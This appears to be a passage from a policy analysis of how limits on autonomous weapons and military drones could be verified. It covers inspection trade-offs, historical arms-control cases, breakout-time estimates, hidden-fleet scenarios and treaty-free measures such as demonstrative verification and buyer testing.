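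Captured recordings show Saddam and his officials discussing whether the inspectors' requests threatened the regime. These recordings are better evidence than a public complaint because the speakers had no foreign audience to persuade. American officials mostly took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons. They had some reason to, since Iraq had concealed real programmes for years after the 1991 war.

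A state may also want to hide how weak it is. Britain resisted inspections of its forces in the early 1930s partly because they would have exposed what the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". France might then have doubted Britain's promise to defend it. An army that has heavily advertised its drone force but has few working drones would have a similar reason to refuse inspectors, even if it had broken no rule.

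### Weapons that are hard to distinguish and found everywhere

The trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) explains the difference with two properties. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and inspectors need more access when it is low. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, and inspectors of a highly integrated technology are more likely to come across unrelated secrets.

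| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Long-range missiles since about 1970: few obstacles | Warships and aircraft: agreements with restricted inspections or none |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Production of nuclear fuel: agreements with intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons, biotechnology: the "dead zone" |

Vaynman and Volpe classified 24 military technologies and found five in the dead zone by 2020, including motor vehicles and spacecraft. The only agreement they found on any of the five was the Biological Weapons Convention, which has serious verification problems. Five cases are too few to show how much the technology contributed to the lack of agreements, but the history of space weapons supports the view that it mattered, because the technology changed while the two rivals stayed the same.

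In the 1960s, American intelligence could identify the purpose of most Soviet satellites, and the two sides banned nuclear weapons in orbit without inspections. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. Soviet negotiators wanted to count the American Space Shuttle as an anti-satellite weapon, and the Americans could not find a way to prove it wasn't. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a comprehensive ban on anti-satellite weapons was impossible to verify, and that disclosing information through inspections could create "an unacceptable risk".

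Limits on autonomous weapons are probably even harder to verify than limits on drones in general, because an inspector would have to distinguish between two military uses of the same machine, which may differ by one setting. The networks that carry these weapons' orders also carry other military traffic. A cable from a drone control centre may carry artillery orders, supply requests and intelligence reports, and a monitor looking for fire commands would have to sort through all of them.

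Vaynman and Volpe suggest limiting how states use technologies such as AI instead of whether they possess them, although violations would then be discovered only after the damage was done. Sealed engagement records follow this approach. An army that keeps them would not have to reveal all its software, but the records describe real operations, which it may guard just as closely.

### Better sensors, better spying

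New technology does not necessarily ease the trade-off. Vaynman (2021), in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, proposes asking how a new tool changes what states can see from outside, how well they can limit what inspectors collect, and how easily the inspected state can hide things. Small satellites let states see more from outside. They photograph bases without anyone's consent, so using their pictures to check a treaty creates no new danger for the state being photographed.

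Tools that need the host's consent depend more on what Vaynman calls demonstrable control: the host can limit what a tool collects and can see that the limit works. A human inspector gives the host only partial control. The host can decide where the inspector goes and for how long, and can confiscate notes, but it cannot control where the inspector looks or what the inspector remembers. A fixed camera with a known resolution gives the host more control. Familiar or even outdated equipment has an advantage because both sides know what it can do.

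Vaynman expected AI to make agreements less likely on balance. AI analyses data faster, but states keep their algorithms secret, so a state cannot tell what a rival's algorithm might infer from the data it hands over. Daley describes the vicious circle that can follow. An inspected state that fears such inferences releases less data, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Politicians on the other side cite this doubt to demand more access, which makes the inspected state more afraid of spying.

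### What traffic gives away without its content

An army has good reason to worry even about a log that omits the content of messages. For example, an inspectorate might record only which of five radio stations in a drone brigade contacted each other, and how often.

| Station | Messages on Monday | Messages on Thursday | In contact with |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 60 | 410 | Q, R, S and T |
| Q | 15 | 130 | P only |
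| R | 15 | 125 | P only |
| S | 15 | 20 | P only |
| T | 15 | 135 | P only |

An enemy who stole this log would guess that P is the command post and that Q, R and T are preparing an attack. S may be in reserve or short of working drones. P is also the obvious station to jam or bomb, since the other four cannot coordinate without it, and the enemy would know where to aim if the log includes positions.

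The enemy could also learn from the log whether its jamming works. If Q had to resend 2% of its messages on Wednesday and 30% on Thursday, a jammer that the enemy switched on Thursday morning is probably in range. Without the log, the enemy would have to work this out from how the drones behave.

Enemies already intercept some of the information that a log of military messages would reveal. Fibre-optic cables and narrow radio beams are much harder to intercept, so a log would help enemies most against the links that an army has protected best. It would also make filler traffic useless. If an army sends 500 messages every day, most of them meaningless, a listener cannot tell from the number of messages that an offensive is coming. An inspectorate would want a list of the genuine fire commands, which would separate them from the filler.

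Delaying the release of communications records reduces the danger of sharing them, but how much depends on what they reveal. A mobile crew's position may be useless to an enemy after a few hours, and a surge in message traffic before an offensive may be useless after a few weeks. A brigade may organise its command the same way for years, so even old records could help an enemy.

Live reporting also makes a weapon easier to find, because the weapon has to transmit. The F-35, an American stealth fighter, can share data with older aircraft over NATO's Link 16 network. The House of Commons Defence Committee's *Unclear for take-off?* (2017) reports that the chief executive of Lockheed Martin UK, part of the company that makes the jet, conceded that using Link 16 made it more detectable. F-35s can communicate with one another over a different link that is harder to intercept. A treaty that required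 stealthy drones to report to an inspectorate during missions would make them easier to detect, just as using Link 16 does for the F-35.

### A monitoring device as a way in

A device that monitors a network has to connect to it. If data can flow both ways, anyone who takes over the device can send false messages or malicious software into the network. The device also has to deliver reports, which could carry stolen data out, and receive software updates, which an intruder could tamper with. If an inspectorate ran devices on the networks of twenty armies, one break-in at its headquarters might give an intruder access to all of them.

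Passive splitters like those proposed for AI data centres would remove part of this risk, because they send nothing back into the network. A checkpoint has to block commands, so it cannot be passive. At worst, a flaw in it could let through a fire command that no operator gave.

The inspected state may also distrust the people who supply the device. In March 1999 Barton Gellman reported in The Washington Post that American intelligence services had secretly used the United Nations inspectors' equipment in Iraq to intercept military communications, most of them unrelated to the weapons the inspectors were looking for. Any army asked to accept a sealed device on its command network could cite this case.

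AI has probably made break-ins easier. An intruder who obtained one monitoring device could use AI agents, like those that rebuild video games' source code, to look for flaws in every other device of the same design.

Many military networks have no connection to the internet, which makes them harder for attackers to reach. A monitoring device that sent its reports over an outside line could create such a connection. Defenders can use the same AI agents as attackers to look for flaws in a device before they install it. This should work best for a device with a few thousand lines of code, and much less well for an ordinary server that runs commercial software.

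### Allies and their fighter jets

Even allies have objected to sharing far less data than an inspectorate would ask for. F-35 operators used a logistics system called ALIS (now ODIN, according to GAO, the US government's audit office) to plan missions, order parts and guide repairs. Some partners feared that the data it sent to the United States would show when and where their jets were flying, according to Defense News' *Two F-35 partners threatened to quit the program. Here's why they didn't* (2019). According to an internal Pentagon document described in the article, at least two countries had threatened to leave the programme or stop sending data. The programme's head, Vice Admiral Mat Winter, said that no partner had ever told him this.

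Official accounts of the data were hard to reconcile. Lockheed Martin told the House of Commons Defence Committee that the US government had an "unlimited rights license" to ALIS technical data. The committee's *Unclear for take-off?* (2018) records the British government's reply that this gave Washington no rights to data that partners entered, and that a partner's sovereign data "is not shared with other partner nations, including the US". Six months later the Pentagon awarded a $26 million contract for a filter. According to the contract notice, quoted in FlightGlobal's *Lockheed to build ALIS data transfer controls*, partners would be able to "review and block messages to prevent sovereign data loss". The British reply addressed who had a right to the data, but the partners were worried about what the system actually sent.

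Israel Defense's *Norway* quotes a Norwegian defence ministry consultant who cited "national considerations" for wanting to keep sensitive F-35 data from the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin. Partner countries probably also had commercial motives. A source had told The Times that Lockheed could end up deciding when the jets flew and what customers paid. By June 2019 Norway, Israel, Britain and Italy had a filter to withhold sensitive data. They still had reasons to share other data, which Lockheed uses to predict repairs and supply parts.

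Lockheed can tolerate a customer that blocks too many messages, because the customer mostly harms itself by waiting longer for parts. An inspectorate could not accept a filter that the inspected state controls, because a state that had broken a treaty would block the messages that showed the violation. Rivals would therefore need a filter that both could check, and they would have to trust it with data that might help the other side win a war.

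### India's long negotiation

The United States required India to sign an agreement on secure communications before it would supply its best encrypted radios and data links. India, a partner but not a treaty ally, took more than a decade to accept. In the meantime, it bought American transport and patrol aircraft with commercial communications equipment instead. Indian critics feared that the American equipment would let the United States track Indian forces or listen to them.

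The two countries signed a version written for India, known as COMCASA, on 6 September 2018. In a joint statement that day, they said the agreement would give India access to advanced defence systems and help it make the best use of its existing American equipment. Indian officials said the text included safeguards against passing on Indian data without consent.

Fear of exposure probably explains only part of the delay. India also bought many of its weapons from Russia and had a long tradition of avoiding military alliances, so any government that signed risked criticism for moving too close to Washington. The technical danger remained in 2018, but India had come to want the equipment and the partnership more, and it had obtained better terms.

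The cases of India and the F-35 partners don't show what a rival would do. Allies and partners worry mainly about leaks, dependence on a supplier and loss of control, while a rival also has to consider that the recipient may bomb the places it learns about. But a rival could also gain more from sharing data. India and the F-35 partners were getting equipment and maintenance in return, whereas a treaty would offer a rival limits on the weapons it fears.

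### The missing protocol on biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention has banned biological weapons since 1975 but has no inspectorate. Negotiators spent more than six years on a protocol that would have added declarations and visits to relevant sites. On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told them the United States could not support it, even with changes. He said the protocol would not improve verification and would put national security and confidential business information at risk.

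In Coe and Vaynman's terms, Mahley claimed that the protocol failed both requirements. The technical argument was reasonable. As Daley points out, a fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological agents, and the plant around it may contain valuable secrets unrelated to weapons. An occasional visit could easily miss a violation and still expose some of those secrets.

But the United States had other reasons to avoid inspections. In September 2001 The New York Times reported that the US government had been running secret biodefence projects, including one that built a small germ factory in Nevada from commercially available equipment to see how easily others could do it. The government considered the work defensive and legal, but inspectors might well have asked about it. Daley also lists export controls among the disputes that made the talks fail. American chemical companies had been subject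 to treaty inspections since 1997, though with US limits on sampling, so the risk to business secrets was probably not decisive by itself.

### When states opened up anyway

The Cold War provides the strongest evidence against treating closed networks as permanent. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually concluded they could not accept the proposal either, because it would have let Soviet inspectors into some of their most sensitive factories.

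The two sides nevertheless signed the treaty, known as INF, in 1987. American officials had narrowed their proposal for monitoring production to one factory, where a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. According to Coe and Vaynman, Soviet leaders had also come to believe that their military's objections had more to do with hiding bureaucratic excess and incompetence than with protecting Soviet power.

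This history supports the model but also exposes a weakness in it. The narrower inspections did reduce the risk. The Soviet reassessment is harder to interpret, because leaders who want an agreement have a reason to decide that its risks are small. Researchers who judge a trade-off's severity mainly by what governments said about it may mistake a political choice for a technical obstacle. Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic opponents have influence over arms control only because the trade-off is usually severe.

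States have also accepted inspections to reassure other states. In 1967 West German officials worried that inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency would steal industrial secrets for the Soviet Union. But according to Vaynman and Volpe, they also saw that the inspections would show Moscow that West Germany was not secretly building a bomb, and so give Moscow less reason to attack. The comparison with drones is imperfect, because nuclear plants are separate from a country's armed forces and inspectors there learn little about those forces.

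Governments have sometimes judged a treaty unverifiable partly for political reasons. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Each number reflected how much doubt a government was willing to accept, and, as Daley notes, neither came from seismologists. The two sides also disagreed about procedures, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

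Opponents of a complete ban on nuclear tests later emphasised that a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. This was possible, but its usefulness depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction, and opponents chose the ones that made cheating look easiest. Opponents of a treaty on autonomous weapons could likewise choose assumptions that make software look easy to hide, since nobody can rule out every way of concealing it.

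Scientists from several countries began working together on ways to detect nuclear tests long before governments agreed on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Their two decades of work narrowed the dispute over nuclear tests, and the treaty adopted many of their methods. Armies could likewise let outside experts attack a monitoring device on a test network, and measure how much sensitive information can be learned from its logs, before anyone had to connect one to a real command network.

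## Combining the measures: which limits could be checked

Trials could measure how often a monitoring device misses a violation, but governments would still have to decide how many misses they can accept, as they had to with nuclear missiles.

### How much verification is enough

The best-known answer is still Paul Nitze's standard of detecting militarily significant violations in time to respond. He set it out at the US Senate's hearings on the INF treaty, saying that a timely response would "deny the other side the benefit of the violation". In 1992, Secretary of State James Baker added that verification should reveal patterns of smaller violations that posed no immediate danger, according to Hafemeister (2005), in *Presidential Report to the Congress*.

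Some violations hardly matter under Nitze's standard. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles under the INF treaty. A 1993 US government report listed six Soviet violations, including two missiles left behind at a base and errors in a declaration. Hafemeister, a physicist who had worked for the Senate committee that examined the treaty, considers none of the six militarily significant.

Nitze's standard doesn't specify which violations are significant or how much warning is enough. In *The Politics of Verification*, Gallagher studied the nuclear test ban talks under presidents from Eisenhower to Clinton. She concluded that even the end of the Cold War had not resolved how much verification is appropriate, and that political coalitions had to work out a compromise each time. Drawing on Gallagher's history, Daley argues that technical evidence narrows the choice, because instruments have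 known detection limits and evasion has drawbacks. Politicians then decide how much of the remaining risk to accept.

Their decision can change with the government. The Reagan administration replaced the 1970s requirement of "adequate" verification with a stricter requirement of "effective" verification, which emphasised on-site inspection, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue*. In 1987 six US government bodies split three to three over whether the Soviet Union had probably exceeded the agreed size limit for underground nuclear tests. They disagreed about how much to correct for geological differences between the American and Soviet test sites. President Reagan broke the tie by charging the Soviet Union with a "likely" violation. Hafemeister, then the State Department's technical lead on nuclear testing, believes the process was political, because the charge eased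 the pressure on Washington to accept a complete test ban. His department was on the losing side, but later measurements supported its view.

The right standard for verifying a limit on autonomous weapons depends on the limit's purpose. Nitze's test suits a limit meant to prevent surprise attacks. It is less suited to a limit meant to protect civilians, because a single autonomous attack on a bus matters a great deal even if it has no effect on the war. Mittelsteadt points out that measures that fail Nitze's test can still reduce harm if a state cannot be sure of escaping discovery. Evidence that arrives a year late, when it is useless against a surprise attack, could therefore still help protect civilians.

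### How fast a fleet could switch

Breakout time is how long a state needs to field a force that breaks a limit after deciding to break it. Suppose an army has 10,000 remotely operated drones and a finished autonomous program. At five minutes per drone, 100 technicians could load the program onto all of them in 8 hours 20 minutes. If the drones accept updates over a network, the army might need less than an hour. The table compares breakout time with the time each measure takes.

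| Measure | When others could learn of the switch |
|---|---|
| Attestation with a record of software changes | At the next challenge, perhaps within a day; much later for drones stored without power |
| Challenge inspection on the chemical weapons timetable | Five days or more after the request, if anyone has a reason to make one |
| Reaction speed and number of sub-swarms | During the first attacks |
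| Wreckage | Days or weeks after the first attacks |
| Telemetry from exercises | About six months after an exercise |
| Sealed engagement records | Some months to about a year after an attack |

Only attestation has much chance of giving a warning before the first attack. If the army stopped answering challenges in peacetime, the sudden silence of 10,000 drones would itself be a warning. In wartime, the silence would be much harder to interpret, because jamming and losses could also cause it.

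A checkpoint could help more by slowing the switch. If a technician needs two hours to open a drone and wire around its checkpoint, 100 technicians working eight hours a day can convert 400 drones a day and need 25 days to convert the whole fleet. Inspectors who opened 50 random drones every week would almost certainly notice. Even if the army stopped after converting 500 drones, inspectors would have a 92% chance of finding at least one of them in a single inspection.

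This calculation depends on the two-hour figure. An army could secretly make replacement parts that a technician can plug in within ten minutes, and the conversion would then take about 17 hours of work. To prevent this, designers would have to build the checkpoint into the release mechanism or the warhead's fuse, where nobody could swap it quickly. Inspectors would also need regular access to the drones, which they are unlikely to have near a front line.

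How much warning a state needs depends on what it can do in response. If it has its own autonomous program ready, it can switch its fleet within a day too, so even a short warning may be enough. But both sides would then have a reason to develop such programs and keep them in reserve. Reserve programs would defeat a treaty that bans the capability, though a treaty that limits only use could survive, with each side relying partly on the threat of switching too.

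### Matching measures to limits

The next table shows the most useful measures for each of the main proposed limits. It applies when the state has agreed to inspections and keeps the required records.

| Limit | Most useful measures | What they could show | Whose consent | How late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human decision for each attack | Checkpoint; sealed records | The right keys signed an order before each declared attack; little about how carefully anyone judged it | Attacking state | Months to a year |
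| No attacks on people | Sealed video; tests of the recognition software; evidence from the scene | What the camera saw; which objects the software accepts; who was hit | Attacking state for video and software; the state where the attack happened for the scene | Days for the scene; months to a year for video |
| Area or duration | Logs of position and time; telemetry from exercises | Where and when each declared weapon fired, if the navigation data are correct | Attacking state | Six months to a year |
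| Group size | Counts by radar or witnesses; register of addresses | How many drones flew together; less about whether they formed one group | None for outside counts; owner for the register | Minutes for counts; months for the register |
| Number of weapons | Declarations; visits to bases and factories; satellites | Numbers of large drones and boats; very little about small drones | Owner, except for satellites | Weeks to a year |

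Limits on area and duration are the easiest of these to verify for a declared attack, because inspectors can compare the measured area and duration with the agreed figures and don't have to judge what an operator was thinking. The limit on attacks against people is the hardest. Video may show a person beside a truck, and inspectors would have to decide, without relying on the software's own label, which of the two it had selected.

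Negotiators could make some limits easier to verify by changing the wording. "No large swarms" would lead to arguments about what counts as one swarm. "No more than 20 armed drones within two kilometres of one another" would be easier to check with radar, although it would also apply to remotely operated drones that happened to be close together.

### A declared fleet and a hidden one

Suppose a state accepts a rule that a human must order each attack. It declares 20,000 attack drones and fits each with a checkpoint and a glass box. Inspectors open random drones at its depots, and every three months they request a random sample of sealed records. The state obeys the rule with all 20,000 declared drones. It also keeps 2,000 drones of the same model, with autonomous software and no checkpoints, in undeclared warehouses.

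The declared fleet would pass every audit whether or not the second fleet existed, so inspectors could not use the audits to detect the second fleet.

They might look for the hidden fleet in the supply chain. With four motors per drone, the declared fleet needs 80,000 motors and the hidden fleet needs 8,000 more. An army could easily explain 10% extra as spares. A hidden fleet of 20,000 drones would double its purchases, which would be much harder to explain, so checks on suppliers would limit the size of a hidden fleet but not rule one out.

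Nitze defended the INF treaty against a similar objection. According to *INF Treaty Safeguards Unprecedented*, a news report on his testimony, he conceded that no verification regime could rule out hidden Soviet missiles. But he said the Soviets could keep a militarily significant secret force only "at great cost and risk", and that the force would become less reliable because they could not flight-test it. Former CIA director William Colby told the same committee that the Soviets could hide several weapons but not "an effective military force" (Los Angeles Times (1988)).

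The Soviet Union had failed to declare 72 SS-23s, a type of missile the treaty banned, which it had supplied to East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria. It said it had supplied them before the treaty took effect. The United States learned of them only in early 1990, when East Germany announced that it was destroying its own. The Soviet Union had declared and destroyed 239 others, so almost a quarter of the known SS-23s had been undeclared. Hafemeister adds that American negotiators had not asked about such arrangements, partly because they did not want to discuss missiles that the United States shared with West Germany. The United States concluded that the Soviet Union had negotiated in bad faith. It kept pressing for the missiles' destruction, but did not let the dispute delay START I.

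Nitze's argument about reliability is much weaker for drones. The state in the example can train its crews on declared drones of the same model, test its targeting software silently during human-flown missions, and copy the results to the hidden fleet. Batteries age and radios become outdated, but neither problem requires a test flight that satellites would notice.

Using the hidden drones is riskier than storing them. Suppose the defenders recover enough wreckage after one attack in 20 to show that a drone had no registered checkpoint. The chance that they have found at least one such wreck is 51% after 14 attacks and 90% after 45. The attacking state could claim that the enemy had tampered with the first wreck, but the claim would become less believable with each new wreck, especially if inspectors had collected some of them.

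If the state sends all 2,000 drones against airfields and radars in one night, the defenders may find 100 wrecks the next morning, which would be excellent evidence of a violation but too late to prevent the damage. The combined measures could therefore discourage a state from using autonomous attacks routinely in a long war, but they would not stop a state that needed to use them only once. Other states would have to rely on informers, intelligence and their own defences against a single mass attack.

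### Two sceptical assessments and a reply

In July 2025, Harack and colleagues rated the verifiability of rules on AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" today and "limited" after five years of serious effort. They deliberately made pessimistic assumptions, including that armies will use AI for very secret purposes.

Some of their reasons concern hardware. A state could show that a drone has too little computing power, memory or electricity for full autonomy, but only by again revealing details of its design. Hardware limits may also be hard to set, because the computers in the Russian Molniya drones cost only a few hundred dollars.

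If a rule covers the AI model itself, inspectors have to show that the approved model is in the weapon and stays there. Harack and colleagues suggest that a device could encrypt the installed model with its own key and report a hash, which inspectors might be able to check even on a wreck. They know of no such device and think building one might take several years. A stricter version would bind one model permanently to one device. That would prevent secret changes, but also the software updates that armies need.

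A chip could also enforce rules during use, much as consumer satellite navigation receivers shut down above certain speeds or altitudes to prevent their use in missiles. Few armies would accept a weapon that might switch itself off in battle. The checks would also use some of the weapon's scarce computing power, and its owner could study them to find a way around them.

Harack and colleagues consider logging more practical because it needs no speculative technology. But it is hard to decide who should read the logs. A computer could assess them without showing them to anyone, but programmers would first have to turn legal requirements into calculations. Human assessors could apply the law more flexibly, but they would learn secrets. As a last resort, Harack and colleagues suggest temporarily isolating the assessors from most of society, though few experts would welcome this.

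Their ratings cover rules about the AI inside a weapon, not limits on general hardware features or deployment. A cap on the number of large uncrewed boats could therefore be easier to verify than the "limited" rating suggests. The rating seems fair for rules on software and human control. AI agents may now help inspectors understand a program, but the owner can still replace it afterwards.

In *Frank Kendall on the trouble with banning autonomous weapons* (2026), Kendall, a human rights lawyer and former US Air Force secretary, doubts that any effective arms control is possible. He argues that target detection and attack planning lie on a continuum with no obvious place for a legal boundary. He sees one sharp boundary, between preparing an attack and pulling the trigger. But the trigger in a modern weapon is probably a digital switch, and a cheating state only has to let the software close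 it. Preventing this would require very detailed design information and very intrusive inspections, which he says states will not permit and could hardly carry out.

He would instead hold people responsible for what their weapons do, from designers and testers to commanders and politicians. A designated official might certify each weapon, as authorities certify that aircraft are safe to fly. He also questions whether a ban is desirable, since he would rather have machines than people fight wars.

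Altmann had already accepted the technical part of this objection in 2024, which is why he favoured sealed records. He thought the main obstacle was a lack of political will, and noted that governments had sometimes rejected arms control they did not want on the pretext that it could not be verified.

Kendall is right about the switch, but his objection is much weaker against checks on attacks that have already happened. His alternative also needs such checks. To punish the person responsible for an unlawful attack, a court has to know whether an operator chose the target, which program was running and who approved it. Sealed records would supply much of that information, and a state that opposes a ban could still keep them.

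Altmann, on the other hand, understates the technical problems. Political will would not make it possible to recover data from a jammed drone that exploded, or to detect attacks that a state had left out of its records. Political will also depends partly on the technology, since a method that leaked less sensitive information would probably make agreement easier.

### Steps that need no treaty

States could start with measures that do not depend on the talks in Geneva. The United Nations' *Work of the Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters* (2026) found that practical measures can work without broader political agreement, but that states tend to stop taking part in measures that stand alone.

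#### Demonstrating restraint in public

*Verification Without a Treaty* (Patton and Podvig, 2025) proposes "demonstrative verification", in which a state makes a public promise, publishes a procedure for checking it and carries out the procedure without needing its rivals to take part. In the paper's main example, a state promises to keep no more than 100 missiles in 300 silos. It publishes a list of all 300 silos and a hash for each of the 200 empty ones, without revealing which silos are empty.

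Every six months, a public source of random numbers selects two hashes, and the state reveals which silos they stand for. It then opens one of the two, chosen at random, while commercial satellites observe. The numbers could come from the EuroMillions lottery or from a Chilean service that uses earthquake and public transport data. The draw is held only a day before the demonstration because removing a missile and its warheads takes many hours.

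If the state secretly kept 150 missiles, 50 of the 200 silos on its list would not be empty. Each demonstration would have a 25% chance of exposing one, and eight demonstrations over four years would have a 90% chance of exposing at least one. To be sure of passing, the state would have to unload 50 missiles before each demonstration and reload them afterwards, which other states would probably notice.

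This does not work for drone software, because technicians could reload it onto the drones well within a day, but it could work for stored weapons. Patton and Podvig suggest placing barriers outside nuclear weapons stores, along with metal reflectors that show up clearly in radar satellite images. A state could do the same at a hangar for large armed drones, so that nobody could remove the drones without moving the barriers.

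The state could also disclose attack records chosen by lottery. Each day it would publish one hash covering all its recorded attacks. Twice a year, a public draw would pick ten attacks, and the state would give the records of those attacks to a neutral body. The state would find it hard to disclose only flattering examples, though it could still leave attacks out of the records.

Patton and Podvig acknowledge that remote monitoring limits what a demonstration can prove. How much outsiders believe also depends on what else they know about the state. In 1991 and 1992 the United States and Russia each promised to remove nuclear weapons from surface ships, without any verification. Patton and Podvig are certain that the United States did so, because its military planning and purchasing are relatively open, but they are less confident that Russia did.

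#### Exchanging data on weapon types

European states have exchanged data on their conventional forces under a treaty and the Vienna Document, a set of political commitments. Altmann notes that they supplied photographs of each type of major weapon, and for tanks also the calibre of the main gun and the unladen weight. He would add remotely operated weapons and their size to the exchanges, and let observers attend manoeuvres.

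A catalogue of declared types would help an investigator identify a wreck and notice a type that no state had declared, though such data would reveal nothing about software. States would give away little by listing drones that they already display at arms fairs.

#### Tests by buyers

A country that buys a weapon can examine it without further permission if the contract gives it that right. According to SIPRI (2026), a research institute in Stockholm, armed forces specify how people will interact with a weapon and review its legality during procurement. The Future Society's *Buyer Beware* (2026) summarises a proposal by George Gor and Kofi Yeboah for African states, which often cannot check suppliers' claims about targeting software. The report cites a 2025 study that counted 167 drone systems with autonomous features acquired by the African Union and 19 African countries between 2000 and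 2024.

Gor and Yeboah would require suppliers to declare autonomous functions, provide test evidence and report incidents. Buyers would test the weapons on delivery and after each update, and could suspend or end the contract if the supplier's claims proved false. Regional experts could share the work, as African states already do for nuclear energy.

For example, a buyer could show a drone 500 mock targets without giving an order to fire. If the drone never released a weapon, the buyer could be 95% confident that it would release one in fewer than about 0.6% of similar cases. The test would still miss a hidden mode that needs a secret signal.

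These tests protect a buyer that wants human control from a supplier that exaggerates how much its system allows. They do little to protect other states from a buyer that wants autonomous weapons, and countries that make their own weapons would not face the tests at all. A buyer with few possible suppliers may also be unable to insist on testing. Even so, buyers would develop test methods and train experts that an inspectorate could later use.

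#### Joint trials

Joint trials can settle technical disputes that separate analyses cannot. The dispute over Soviet nuclear tests continued until 1990, when measurements made at the Soviet test site in 1988 and a better correction for geology led the United States to withdraw its charge of non-compliance. *The politics of verification* (Van Der Vink and Paine, 1993) reports that the talks on test limits between 1982 and 1990 changed attitudes towards Soviet compliance and produced new verification procedures. It also finds that technical arguments were misused for political ends.

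The hardware trials that Altmann wants for glass boxes could follow the example of those Britain and Norway held for warhead verification. Diplomats could practise negotiating at the same time. At a three-day workshop described in VCDNP's *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (2026), 25 people simulated a negotiation on verifying warheads. The group included people from every United Nations regional group and some from nuclear-armed states.

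Daley wants such work on AI to proceed in short cycles, starting with parallel national or unofficial exercises if necessary. The participants should agree in advance what kind of cheating to test, disclose who is funding the work, publish the uncertainty in their results and let others repeat the work. A panel that both sides trust could handle the most sensitive parts.

In a trial for drones, one team could operate 100 machines with checkpoints and secretly commit 30 violations, such as automated approvals, missing records and bypassed checkpoints. If a second team, acting as inspectors, found 21 of them, the true detection rate for violations of that kind would probably be between about 50% and 85%. A third team, acting as the enemy, could study the same logs and report how much it learned about the drones' tactics and command posts.
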